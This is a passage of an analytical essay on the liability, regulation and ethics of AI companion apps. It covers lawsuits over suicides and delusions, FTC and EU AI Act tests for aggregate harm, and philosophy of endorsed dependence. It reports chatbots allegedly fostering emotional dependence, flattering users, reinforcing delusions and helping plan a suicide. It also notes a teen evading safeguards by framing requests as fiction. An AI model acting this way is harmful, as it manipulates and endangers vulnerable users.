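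Seven more suits followed in November 2025. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) describes them all as product-liability actions. Batt and Dinçer work for the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs in some of the later cases. Orlins counts four suicides and three cases in which delusions led to psychiatric care. California has since grouped many of the OpenAI suits so that one court can manage them.

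The suits differ in how closely they concern companion design:

| Suit | Main allegation | Is engagement or dependence part of the alleged defect? |
|---|---|---|
| Gavalas v. Google | Gemini acted as a man's wife and encouraged his delusions and suicide | Yes, expressly |
| Madison v. OpenAI | ChatGPT became a woman's confidante, lover and finally her God | Yes, together with sycophancy |
| Habib v. OpenAI | Conversations about philosophy led a boy to see death as freedom | Yes, together with weak safeguards |
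| Raine v. OpenAI | ChatGPT isolated a boy and helped him plan his suicide | Partly |
| Soelberg's estate v. OpenAI | ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusions before he killed his mother and himself | Partly |
| Wan v. OpenAI | ChatGPT planned a woman's withdrawal from epilepsy medication | No; the alleged defect is medical advice |

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, first used Gemini for writing, shopping and travel plans. His family alleges that Google designed it to "never break character, maximize engagement through emotional dependency" and treat distress as a storytelling opportunity, according to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*. When he asked whether they were role-playing, Gemini allegedly dismissed the question (The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini*). If the transcripts support this, they weaken the defence that adults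 know they are talking to fiction. The family will also need Google's own records to prove that it trained Gemini to create dependency.

Christian Faith Madison died in June 2025 at age 29. Her family calls GPT-4o "excessively sycophantic" and alleges that the chatbot created emotional dependence and told her she would return after death in a purified form. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die* reports that OpenAI disputes the allegations. OpenAI has admitted that a 2025 update to GPT-4o was too flattering, which may help the family, but they still have to connect that flaw to what the model told her.

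The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026, say he had no history of mental illness, so OpenAI may find it harder to blame an existing condition in their suit. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that they also say his use was occasional and not excessive for nearly three years. That is harder to reconcile with a claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement, although they allege that his conversations changed in January 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the suit in October alongside two others, for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that those two suits allege ChatGPT manipulated Hill and Works for months and caused psychosis.

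Similar suits continued through 2026. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). A North Carolina couple say that Gemini on a school laptop led their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession" (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). In the Wan case, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the family wants a firm rule against prescription advice. The family could win without showing that the chatbot formed a relationship with the patient.

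Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. Their estates sued OpenAI separately, his in federal court and hers in state court. OpenAI argued that the federal suit shouldn't proceed alongside the state suit, but the federal judge disagreed on 13 April 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports his reasoning that whether ChatGPT's design caused the mother's death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's suicide. He didn't decide either question.

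### The companies' defences

In its answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI says Adam broke its terms of use, was under 18 and lacked parental consent, and got around the safeguards by saying he was creating a character for a story. It also says ChatGPT referred him to crisis resources more than 100 times. Ferra.ru's *OpenAI попыталась оправдаться за доведение подростка до суицида их ботом ChatGPT*, a Russian-language report, adds that OpenAI cited his history of depression and medication that could worsen suicidal thoughts. The report says the case will go to a jury.

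Misuse is a stronger defence if the maker couldn't have foreseen it. A teenager who ignores the terms of use or disguises a question as fiction is fairly predictable, so such misuse may reduce the damages rather than defeat the claim. The crisis referrals help OpenAI show that it had safeguards, but they also suggest that its system repeatedly detected the risk. Google likewise says that Gemini told Gavalas it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

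A user's prior illness matters most to causation. A defendant can be liable for making an existing illness worse, so depression doesn't automatically defeat a claim, but it gives the jury another explanation for the user's death. A family that relies only on the timing of the conversations will struggle to rule out that explanation. Messages showing that the chatbot discouraged the user from seeking help would be much better evidence.

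OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT can't be a product, let alone a defective one, when it asked a federal court in October 2026 to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In a related suit it argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiffs amended several claims, and on 25 November OpenAI was again seeking dismissal (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The Garcia ruling doesn't bind the judge in these cases, because one federal district judge doesn't have to follow another.

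The free-speech defence is also unresolved. In July 2026 a court ordered Google to defend a defamation suit over its AI's statements about the activist Robby Starbuck (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). That ruling doesn't imply that AI output is unprotected, since defamation law has always imposed liability for some speech.

Section 230 looks like a weaker defence for chatbots than for social networks, because a company's own model generates the replies. At a 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Dick Durbin said Sam Altman had agreed on a podcast that the law doesn't apply to generative AI. Altman replied that he didn't yet know the right approach and that toolmakers and users both bore responsibility. Marcus reprints the exchange in *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all*. Altman's opinion doesn't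 settle what the statute means, though plaintiffs will presumably quote it.

### The verdicts against Meta

The first California trial over addictive social media began with jury selection on 27 January 2026. It was a bellwether, a test case meant to guide the handling of thousands of similar suits, according to Tech Justice Law's *January 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup & Analysis* (2026). Snap and TikTok settled shortly before the trial (Education Week, *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial Over Youth Addiction*, 2026), leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. The jury found both liable for harm to a minor and awarded millions of dollars.

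On 9 June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes her reasoning. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content, and she had repeatedly told the jury not to base liability on anything Section 230 protected. On the First Amendment, she similarly distinguished liability for a platform's design from liability for what people say on it. Meta said it expected the ruling to be overturned on appeal.

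A New Mexico jury also found against Meta in 2026, in a child-safety case the state brought under its consumer-protection law. That verdict is closer than the California verdict to the US test for unfair practices, but a state enforcing its own law doesn't have to prove that a product injured a particular child.

The California verdict shows that a jury can accept that engagement features harmed someone's mental health, despite the other influences on a young person's life. The verdict was for negligence, because the judge had rejected strict product liability claims in 2023. The case concerned a minor who survived, so the jury didn't have to decide whether a suicide had broken the chain of causation.

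Design will be harder to separate from content for a companion. A jury can consider endless scrolling without considering any particular video, but a companion's message asking the user to stay is both a design feature that retains users and content. The companion's maker therefore has a weaker Section 230 defence than Meta, but a stronger First Amendment defence. Mondaq cautions that courts may treat language models differently from social networks, and that the law will remain unsettled until appeals courts rule.

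### The invented app in a personal suit

If one of the 1,000 users who deteriorated sued the maker of the invented app, she would have a promising risk-benefit argument. She could argue that the app's pleading was a design defect because a plain goodbye would have been safer and cheap.

Causation would be much harder to prove. If the app doubled the risk of serious deterioration, about 500 of the 1,000 cases would have happened anyway. The probability that the app caused any one of them, if nothing else distinguishes them, is

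(relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk = (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 50%.

A civil plaintiff normally has to show that her claim is more than 50% likely to be true. On these figures alone, all 1,000 users could narrowly lose, even though the app had injured half of them. If the app had tripled the risk, the probability that it injured any given user would be 67%, and each would have a good argument.

A plaintiff's own records could be decisive in proving that the companion caused her harm, for example if they show that she stopped sleeping only after it began begging her at midnight to stay. For a failure-to-warn claim, she would also have to show that she would have heeded a warning, which would be difficult because most users are glad of the extra time.

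### From private suits to regulation

A family's victory wouldn't establish that a company had broken Section 5 of the FTC Act or Article 5 of the AI Act. A missing age check could make an app defective without manipulating anyone, so it wouldn't violate the European ban on manipulative techniques. The FTC can't win an unfairness case if users could reasonably have avoided the injury, whereas in most product cases a user's carelessness only reduces her damages. A company might also win a suit only because one person's illness had several plausible causes, so a regulator could still find that it broke the law.

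The suits may be more useful to regulators as a source of evidence. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, a family can ask what reward the company used in training, what its experiments showed and who objected. The answers might prove that the company foresaw serious harm, which matters under both the European and the American tests. Even before trial, Garcia cited concerns among Google employees that users would read too much into a chatbot's words. The judge accepted these as enough to infer that Google knew of the danger, though Goldman points out that later safety improvements might have changed that conclusion.

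European plaintiffs will have a similar tool under the revised product-liability directive, which lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and presume a defect if they refuse. Confidentiality orders can keep the documents from the public in either system. A settlement can also end a case before a jury sees them, as happened in Garcia, and a regulator may then have to demand the evidence from the company.

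## Do small harms to many users add up?

Hardly anyone would sue alone over a lost quarter of an hour. Class actions can combine many small claims, but a regulator can act on small losses to a million users without waiting for any of them to sue. Discussions of companion apps often run together three kinds of harm that the law treats differently:

- **A tiny loss to everyone.** Each user stays up a few minutes later than she meant to.
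- **A grave harm to a few.** Most users are fine, but a small number become seriously ill.
- **Slow accumulation in one person.** No single evening does any damage, but after a year she sleeps badly and has lost touch with her friends.

The same feature could cause a tiny loss to every user, grave harm to a few, and harm that builds up gradually in individual users. Only the tiny losses have to be added up across people to count as serious. Grave harm is serious for each person who suffers it, however few they are, and gradual harm can become serious within one person's life.

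### What the invented app's numbers hide

The tuning adds 15 minutes a day for each of the hypothetical app's million users, or 250,000 hours a day in total. Of those users, 1,000 become seriously worse. If one in 2,000 would have deteriorated anyway, the app caused about 500 of those cases.

The first figure is large because it is a small number multiplied by a million. A software update that made each of a million users wait one minute would take up almost 17,000 hours in total, but few people would call that a public health problem.

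The average may also hide a more serious harm to some users. If all the extra time came from 5% of users, 50,000 people would each be spending five more hours a day with the companion. It is reasonable to worry about such people because ChatGPT's heaviest users fared worst on average in the research that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, though heavy use may not have been the cause. A regulator should find out how the extra minutes are distributed before arguing about whether they add up.

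### The American rule on small harms

In its 1980 policy statement, the FTC said it was not concerned with "trivial or merely speculative harms". A footnote adds that an injury may be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people", or if it creates a significant risk of concrete harm. The first could cover the lost minutes, and the second fits the rare serious illness. The FTC didn't explain how a small harm differs from a trivial one.

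The best precedent is *Orkin Exterminating Company Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* (Clark, 1988), in which a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that an injury was substantial even though each customer's annual loss might be small. Between 1966 and 1975 Orkin, a pest-control company, sold termite guarantees that lasted for the lifetime of a building as long as the customer paid a fixed annual fee. In August 1980 it began notifying about 207,000 of these customers that the fee would rise by 40% or to $25, whichever was greater. The increase brought in about $7.5 million by the end of 1984. Spread over the roughly 143,000 customers whose fees had risen, this is about $53 each, or $13 a year.

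He also quoted Justice Brandeis's reason for the rule. Brandeis wrote in 1929, long before modern class actions, that no private suit will stop a practice when the total loss is serious but each victim's loss is too small to sue over.

Courts have repeated the rule since, but sometimes in cases where the individual harms were not small. McKeown (2010), in *FTC v. Neovi, Inc*, applied it to a website that let people create cheques without checking that they owned the bank account. Accounts that the company later froze for fraud had produced nearly 155,000 cheques worth more than $402 million, or about $2,600 each. *Orkin* would therefore help the FTC more than *Neovi* in a case against a companion app.

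Regulators have also disagreed about whether to consider the number of people harmed or their share of all customers. When the FTC settled with Apple in 2014 over children's in-app purchases, Commissioner Joshua Wright dissented partly because so few of Apple's customers were affected. The majority replied that a company with a vast number of customers may not injure many of them just because they are a small percentage of the total. On the majority's approach, 500 extra serious illnesses would count in full even if they affected only 0.05% of users.

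### Time, attention and mood

Orkin's customers mostly lost money, which is easy to add up. The FTC also counted a nonmonetary injury, the lost certainty of a fixed price, but the customers who suffered it had also been overcharged.

Case law gives some support to treating lost time as an injury. According to the FTC, the court in the 2016 ruling against Amazon over children's in-app purchases held that "the time spent seeking refunds for those charges constitutes additional injury". The law firm Ropes & Gray's *District Court Ruling in FTC v. Amazon Carries Implications for Data* (2016) criticised this as inconsistent with decisions in other cases. Even if the court was right, the users had lost money as well as time, so the ruling doesn't establish that lost time alone is enough.

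Extra time with a companion is also harder to count as harm than time spent chasing a refund, because the conversation may be the best part of someone's day. The FTC would need to estimate how much of the extra time users didn't want to spend, and the company would dispute the estimate. If it were a tenth, the total would fall from 250,000 hours a day to 25,000.

Lost attention is harder to measure. A user who keeps wondering at work what her companion will say tonight has lost some of it, but there is no accepted unit for how much. A slight drop in mood is probably the weakest basis for a case, because the FTC ordinarily gives emotional effects no weight, even when a million users have them.

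The FTC would have a stronger case if it could show that users lost money. Suppose the companion had a million users, and its pleas led one in ten to keep a $10 monthly plan for a month longer than they wanted. The total loss would be $1 million, and the case would look a lot like *Orkin*, although the FTC would still have to show that users couldn't reasonably have cancelled.

### Scale and the individual in Europe

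In its guidelines on Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant (paragraph 92) but requires each individual effect to be material and significant (paragraph 91).

One way to reconcile the two is to require a minimum effect on each person. An authority would first ask whether the harm is serious for the people who suffer it, and the number of such people would then strengthen the case. On this reading, a million users losing fifteen minutes each would never reach the threshold. The alternative is to let scale make up for a small individual effect, as the American rule does. The Commission gives this a little support. It considers bruises and temporary discomfort too minor to qualify, but still tells authorities to consider the scale of such harm.

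Treating the individual effect as a minimum seems the better reading, because it gives both paragraphs a purpose and fits the Commission's view that the ban should be narrow. The nature-conservation judgments behind the Commission's analysis offer little support for adding up small harms across users. In one of them, *Sweetman*, a planned road in Ireland would have permanently destroyed about 1.5 hectares of protected limestone pavement. Small losses to a protected site add up because they damage the same site, whereas small harms to a million users fall on separate people.

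The same reasoning helps a regulator when harm builds up slowly in one person, since the Commission lets repeated small effects count together. A companion that makes one user lose half an hour of sleep every night for a year is therefore a more promising case than one that makes a million people lose half an hour each on a single night.

#### Harm to a group

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits significant harm to a "group of persons" as well as to an individual. A lawyer could argue that small losses therefore add up, since a group might suffer significantly even if no member does. But the Commission insists on significant individual effects, which counts against reading "group" as merely the sum of its members' losses.

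The reference to group harm matters more when the harm is greater than the sum of separate losses. If half the teenagers in a town spent their evenings with AI companions, the other half would have fewer people to go out with, including those who had never installed an app. The Commission's examples of group harm similarly include damage to people who share an ethnic origin or gender with the victims of deepfakes.

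Article 5(1)(b), the ban on exploiting vulnerable people, mentions harm only to "that person or another person". The Commission still interprets it as covering harm to groups (paragraph 120), because a recital to the Act refers to groups in connection with both bans. The Commission suggests that exploiting children could lead to more mental illness across society, higher healthcare costs and lower productivity.

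This reading would help an authority bring a case about a companion used by many children. But it could be challenged, because the legislators included "group of persons" in one provision and omitted it from the description of harm in the next. A recital can't override an article. An authority would be safer relying on serious harm to identifiable children and using the wider effects as supporting evidence.

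#### The two laws compared

If the app caused the harm and the other conditions hold, the two laws would probably treat the invented app's figures as follows.

| Harm | US unfairness test | Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes a day for each of 1 million users | Possibly substantial, if users didn't want to spend the time and a court accepts lost time alone | Probably not significant, because each user's loss is small |
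| Serious deterioration in 1 user in 1,000 | Substantial, but the FTC must weigh it against benefits to other users | Significant for each person, with no separate weighing of benefits |
| Slow decline in one user over a year | Counts once it damages her health or costs her money | Repeated small effects can count together |

Small losses are more likely to count under the American test than under the European one. The European test makes it harder to excuse a serious harm to a few users on the grounds that many others are satisfied.

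### OpenAI's weekly estimates

Even a rate of one in 1,000 can amount to many people when a company has a very large number of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many weekly users showed signs of trouble. The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, the figure Sam Altman had given earlier that month.

| Sign detected | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
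|---|---|---|
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

These numbers are the basis for headlines such as TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the more cautious figure of hundreds of thousands of people at risk each week.

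Adding the rows together would double-count people who show more than one sign. Multiplying by 52 to get a yearly total would be wrong too, because the same people may appear week after week. OpenAI also warns that its methods may change and that detecting rare events produces false alarms. If 1,000 people in a million were in crisis, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 people correctly and 999 incorrectly.

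More importantly, these figures measure how common the signs are among users, not how often ChatGPT causes them. People who are thinking about suicide talk to friends, search the web and phone helplines, and some now talk to a chatbot. In a 2023 US government survey, about 5% of American adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. If the invented app's users resembled ChatGPT's, about 1,500 of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, even if the companion had never asked anyone to stay. That is more than the 1,000 users whose deterioration a regulator might want to blame on the app.

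The estimate for emotional attachment is closer to the harm in question because it measures attachment to ChatGPT itself. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. This definition of dependence is stricter than the one in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where about 23% of participants fitted a "dependency" profile, roughly 150 times OpenAI's estimate. The populations also differ, but a gap this large shows how much any total depends on the definition. Someone who had withdrawn from her friends before she started using ChatGPT could still show the same signs.

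OpenAI says an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its policy on emotional reliance by about 80%. The figure measures the model's replies. To learn whether the earlier replies had made people dependent, OpenAI would have to compare outcomes for users who received the new version and similar users who didn't.

The estimates are still useful to a regulator, because OpenAI can no longer say it doesn't know that many vulnerable people use its product. Weekly counts may miss harm that builds up slowly, but companies are getting better at detecting some kinds of it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, because a message can look harmless on its own. The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A company that can track those risks across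 conversations would have some difficulty claiming that it couldn't track growing dependence, though many users might object to being watched that closely.

### Parfit's harmless torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates imperceptible harms in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by imagining a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can feel, but by the end the pain is severe. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

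Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that these torturers do nothing wrong. One explanation for why they act wrongly is that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. Another is that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm.

A companion that wears one user down over a year resembles the original routine, because one company sends all the messages. That company can't excuse the result by showing that each message was harmless. A user's whole phone is more like the revised routine. A companion, a game and several video feeds may each take 20 minutes of her evening, and each company can truthfully say that its share did her no harm. The law has more trouble with this case because it judges one company's practice at a time. But McKeown held that a company that helped to cause a substantial injury can't defend itself by saying that someone else would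 have harmed the same people anyway.

Parfit's argument gives much less support to adding up the 250,000 hours. Each of his victims ends up in agony, but no single user of the app bears the total loss. If the extra time is spread evenly, each user loses a quarter of an hour a day.

#### Must one turn make the difference?

Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that some turns of the switch must make a noticeable difference, or the victim could never get from comfort to agony. He concluded that each torturer is to blame for risking being one who makes a noticeable difference. Julia Nefsky replied that "noticeable" is too vague for this to follow, just as no single hair separates a bald man from one who isn't. Either view gives a regulator good reason to compare whole versions of a companion over months instead of looking for the message that did the damage.

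Warren Quinn's 1990 puzzle of the self-torturer is even closer to the situation of a companion's user. A man wears a device that can deliver a thousand levels of electric current. Each week he can accept $10,000 to raise the current by one level, but he can never lower it. He can't feel the difference between one level and the next, so accepting always seems sensible. Eventually he is in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to the start. Quinn thought the man should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. A user who decides to log off at eleven is doing something similar, and a companion's messages begging her to stay put pressure on her to abandon that plan.

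#### Can trivial losses outweigh a grave one?

Other philosophers deny that small losses to different people ever add up to a grave one. John Taurek argued in 1977 that suffering doesn't sum across people, because nobody experiences the total. In a 1998 example from T. M. Scanlon, Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving extremely painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would mean interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many millions are watching.

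This view is compatible with *Orkin*. Stopping Orkin's overcharges did no grave harm to anyone, so the FTC never had to weigh many small losses against one person's disaster. Someone who agrees with Scanlon can still think that $7.5 million in overcharges is worth stopping, but can't accept that a million lost quarter-hours are as bad as a death, or that a regulator should deal with them before the 500 serious illnesses.

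His view is more awkward for the app's maker, whose best defence in the United States is that hundreds of thousands of people enjoy the product. If trivial losses can't add up to a grave one, it is hard to see why modest pleasures should together outweigh 500 serious illnesses.

Alastair Norcross pointed out in 1997 that most people accept speed limits that lead to some deaths because lower limits would inconvenience a great many drivers, so they already let small benefits to many people outweigh deaths. A companion's maker could likewise argue that the small benefits of companionship to many users outweigh serious harm to a few. But if the maker counts every pleasant quarter of an hour users spend with the companion, it has to let the regulator count the unwanted time too.

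## Is dependence that users endorse a harm?

Endorsed dependence is emotional dependence that the user, on reflection, approves of and wants to keep. Suppose a woman of 50 talks to her AI companion for an hour every evening. She knows it is software and that its maker profits when she keeps using it. She has thought about how much she relies on it, approves of that, and would be badly upset to lose it. She also sleeps well, goes to work and sees her sister on Sundays.

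The trials' scales might well classify her as dependent, but they can't show whether that dependence is bad for her. If it is, a regulator could count many contented users as harmed; otherwise, a company could cite those users in its defence.

### Is she worse off?

The answer depends partly on what one compares her life with. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), a philosophical analysis of companion design, uses a counterfactual account of harm, on which a feature harms someone if she would have been better off without it. The alternative may be no companion or one designed differently. The woman may be better off than if she spent her evenings alone with the television, but worse off than if her companion comforted her just as well and encouraged her to join a choir. The second comparison is more relevant to the dispute over engagement tuning, which is about how companies design companions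 rather than whether companions should exist.

Whether endorsed dependence is a harm also depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is pleasure and the absence of suffering, so to them a user's approval of her dependence is only evidence of how she feels. Her grief at losing the companion would count against the dependence only if that loss occurred, and several years of pleasant evenings might outweigh a miserable month at the end. But the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that the pleasure may not last beyond the evening.

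Desire theories hold that a life goes well when people get what they want. The simplest version implies that the woman's dependence is good for her, because she wants the companion and has it. Derek Parfit objected to this version by imagining a drug that gives no pleasure but makes the user wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose. A free lifetime supply would satisfy thousands of desires without making the user better off. Parfit suggested instead counting people's preferences about their lives as a whole. Most people would rather never have taken the drug, whereas the woman prefers her life with the companion.

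A stricter version counts only what she would want if she were well informed. She would need to know how the company selects the companion's replies, how likely it is to shut the service down, and how people like her fared after they quit. She might still want to keep the companion. A company could get some idea of what informed users would want by giving this information to a random sample of users and seeing how many changed their habits.

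Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Aristotle thought that friends wish each other well and know that they do, which a chatbot arguably can't do. But an evening without friendship, such as one spent on crosswords, isn't necessarily harmful. On this view, the companion harms the woman if it displaces something better. *Harmful Traits* accordingly lists weaker human relationships and less contact with the physical world as harms in their own right, separate from unhappiness. If the woman stopped seeing her sister, that would be a loss even if neither of them minded. A housebound man with no one to see would lose much less by relying on a companion.

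Robert Nozick's 1974 experience machine is the standard test of these theories. The machine would give someone any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank believing it was all real. Nozick thought most people would refuse because they want to do things, not just experience doing them. If he is right, pleasure isn't all that matters.

The woman's companion differs from Nozick's machine because she knows it is software and it takes up one hour of her day rather than her whole life. His example therefore counts more heavily against a companion that claims to be human or takes up most of a user's waking hours.

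People's reactions to the machine may also reflect a preference for whatever they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, about half chose to stay. A user who says she would never give up her companion may be showing the same preference.

### Is the approval her own?

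Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes he didn't, whereas a willing addict is glad to want it. Frankfurt thought the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will. But he thought the addict's will isn't free, because he would take the drug even if he changed his mind. The woman resembles the willing addict in approving of her desire, but her approval doesn't show whether she could stop if she changed her mind.

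Frankfurt's account also leaves out how the approval arose. Jon Elster's 1983 work on adaptive preferences starts from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People often stop wanting what they can't have without noticing. A man who has given up on making friends may come to believe that people are tiring anyway and that he prefers his companion. Elster distinguished this from deliberately adjusting one's wishes. If the man had tried a walking club and a dating site, disliked both and settled on the companion, his preference would be much less suspect.

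Martha Nussbaum argued that when women who have never had enough food or education say they are satisfied, governments shouldn't take this as proof that they have what they need. Her list of central human capabilities includes affiliation, the ability to live with others and care about them, so on her view a lonely man's contentment with a chatbot wouldn't excuse a society that had left him without company. Uma Narayan replied that women who accept a constraint are often making a sensible bargain in a bad situation, and that treating them as dupes is insulting. A lonely man who settles for a chatbot could be making the same kind of bargain.

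Adaptive preference is a better criticism of a user's loneliness than of the app, since the app's maker didn't put human company out of her reach. A criticism of the app has to examine how it shaped her preference, as John Christman's 1991 historical account of autonomy does. On his account, a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to the process, provided that nothing in the process stopped her from reflecting. To apply this test, a user could read her old conversations alongside the company's records of which replies kept users online. Her attachment would pass if she didn't mind what she found and fail if she felt manipulated, even if she had been happy with the app until then.

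### Approval that the product helped to create

A companion tuned to please users will win some approval whether or not it is good for them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering replies more highly even though those replies made them less willing to repair a relationship.

Users' approval of a design is weaker evidence that it is good for them if the design has been tuned to win their approval. Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator thinks a design is equally likely to be good or bad for a user. If 90% of users approve of a good design and 30% approve of a bad one, a user's approval raises the probability that the design is good for her from 50% to 75%. If tuning leads 80% to approve of a bad design, while 90% still approve of a good one, the probability rises only to 53%.

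Users' approval can also make a product harder to correct. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its withdrawal. On that argument, users' attachment is itself a safety problem.

Regulators should not dismiss a user's approval of an AI companion just because the product influenced it. Marriage, religion and music also shape the people who come to value them, and few people would have predicted at 20 what they would love at 50. If regulators ignored all approval that a product had influenced, nothing a user said could count in the product's favour.

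Critics of companions also rely on users' testimony when it is unfavourable. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a survey by Chandra and colleagues in which 283 people with mental health problems reported bad experiences, including overreliance, regret and loss of agency. If reports of regret are evidence of harm, reports of satisfaction must also be some evidence of benefit. The review also cites a survey in which 827 companion users widely acknowledged the risk of dependency, so many of them presumably aren't naive about it.

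A reasonable approach is to look for approval that the disputed design is less likely to have produced. Researchers could ask people before they become attached, after they learn how the tuning works, or after a few weeks away from the app. They could also ask former users.

### People, medicines and pets

Dependence isn't harmful just because the prospect of loss is distressing, since most people would be distressed to lose a husband or a sister. But a husband has needs of his own and depends on his wife in return. And if he sulked whenever she went out, her devotion to him wouldn't excuse it.

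People with diabetes depend on insulin, and hardly anyone thinks it harms them. Some antidepressants cause withdrawal symptoms even in patients who have never craved the drug, so doctors distinguish physical dependence from addiction and reduce the dose gradually. Doctors therefore accept dependence when the benefit is worth it, but they are also expected to warn patients and help them stop safely. Few people would excuse a doctor who raised doses to sell more pills, even if his patients said they were happy.

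Losing a pet may be the closest comparison to losing an AI companion. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for ever. Users rated how much they would mourn each one on a 100-point scale, giving a pet 75, their Replika 64 and a favourite brand 47. They also expected to mourn their Replika more than a favourite car, app or game character, but they expected losing it to be no more disappointing than losing the app. This suggests that they saw it as more than a useful product. The sample was not typical, because Replika's chief executive helped to recruit it through the company's channels.

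Clinicians don't call strong attachment alone an addiction. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a paper on the loss of AI mental-health tools, lists preoccupation, loss of control, tolerance, withdrawal and continued use despite harm as possible signs of compulsive AI use. Preoccupation and distress also occur in ordinary love and bereavement, so loss of control and impairment are better evidence of compulsion. The woman shows neither, but if she repeatedly tried and failed to cut down to half an hour, or lost her job because she stayed up talking, her approval would no longer be good evidence that she was all right.

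### When Replika changed

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data. The company then removed erotic role-play, a paid feature of Replika, for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". Users said they felt heartbroken and sexually rejected, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka restored the feature for people who had signed up before February.

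De Freitas and colleagues used software to classify the emotions in 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February.

| Period | Positive posts per day | Negative posts per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before 3 February | 24 | 23 |
| From 3 February | 60 | 141 |

The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, but over the same weeks in 2022 it had fallen by one point. The share stayed high on almost every day until the data ended. A later Replika update had no such effect, so the change in February probably caused the rise.

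However, the posts don't directly measure harm. A post demanding a refund counts as negative, and people with nothing to complain about may not have posted. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review by relationship scientists, reports that De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed users shortly after the update. Those who felt their companion was no longer the same one mourned more and reported worse mental health. The survey comes closer to measuring harm, but users who were already unhappy may have been quicker to see a change.

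Changes that didn't involve sex could also upset users. According to *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026), an update in December 2020 had wiped companions' accumulated history with their users, and people on Replika's forum responded with grief rather than annoyance at a fault.

Other users had never wanted the erotic feature. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) describes complaints about uninvited sexual behaviour, including one from a user who had told the chatbot they were a minor. Some users considered the chatbot's affection a trick to sell the premium plan. A company can't treat one group's approval as another's consent, although it could have let each adult choose.

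### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days. It withdrew the model again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the retired models would remain available to software developers, but that access was of little use to most people who missed a companion.

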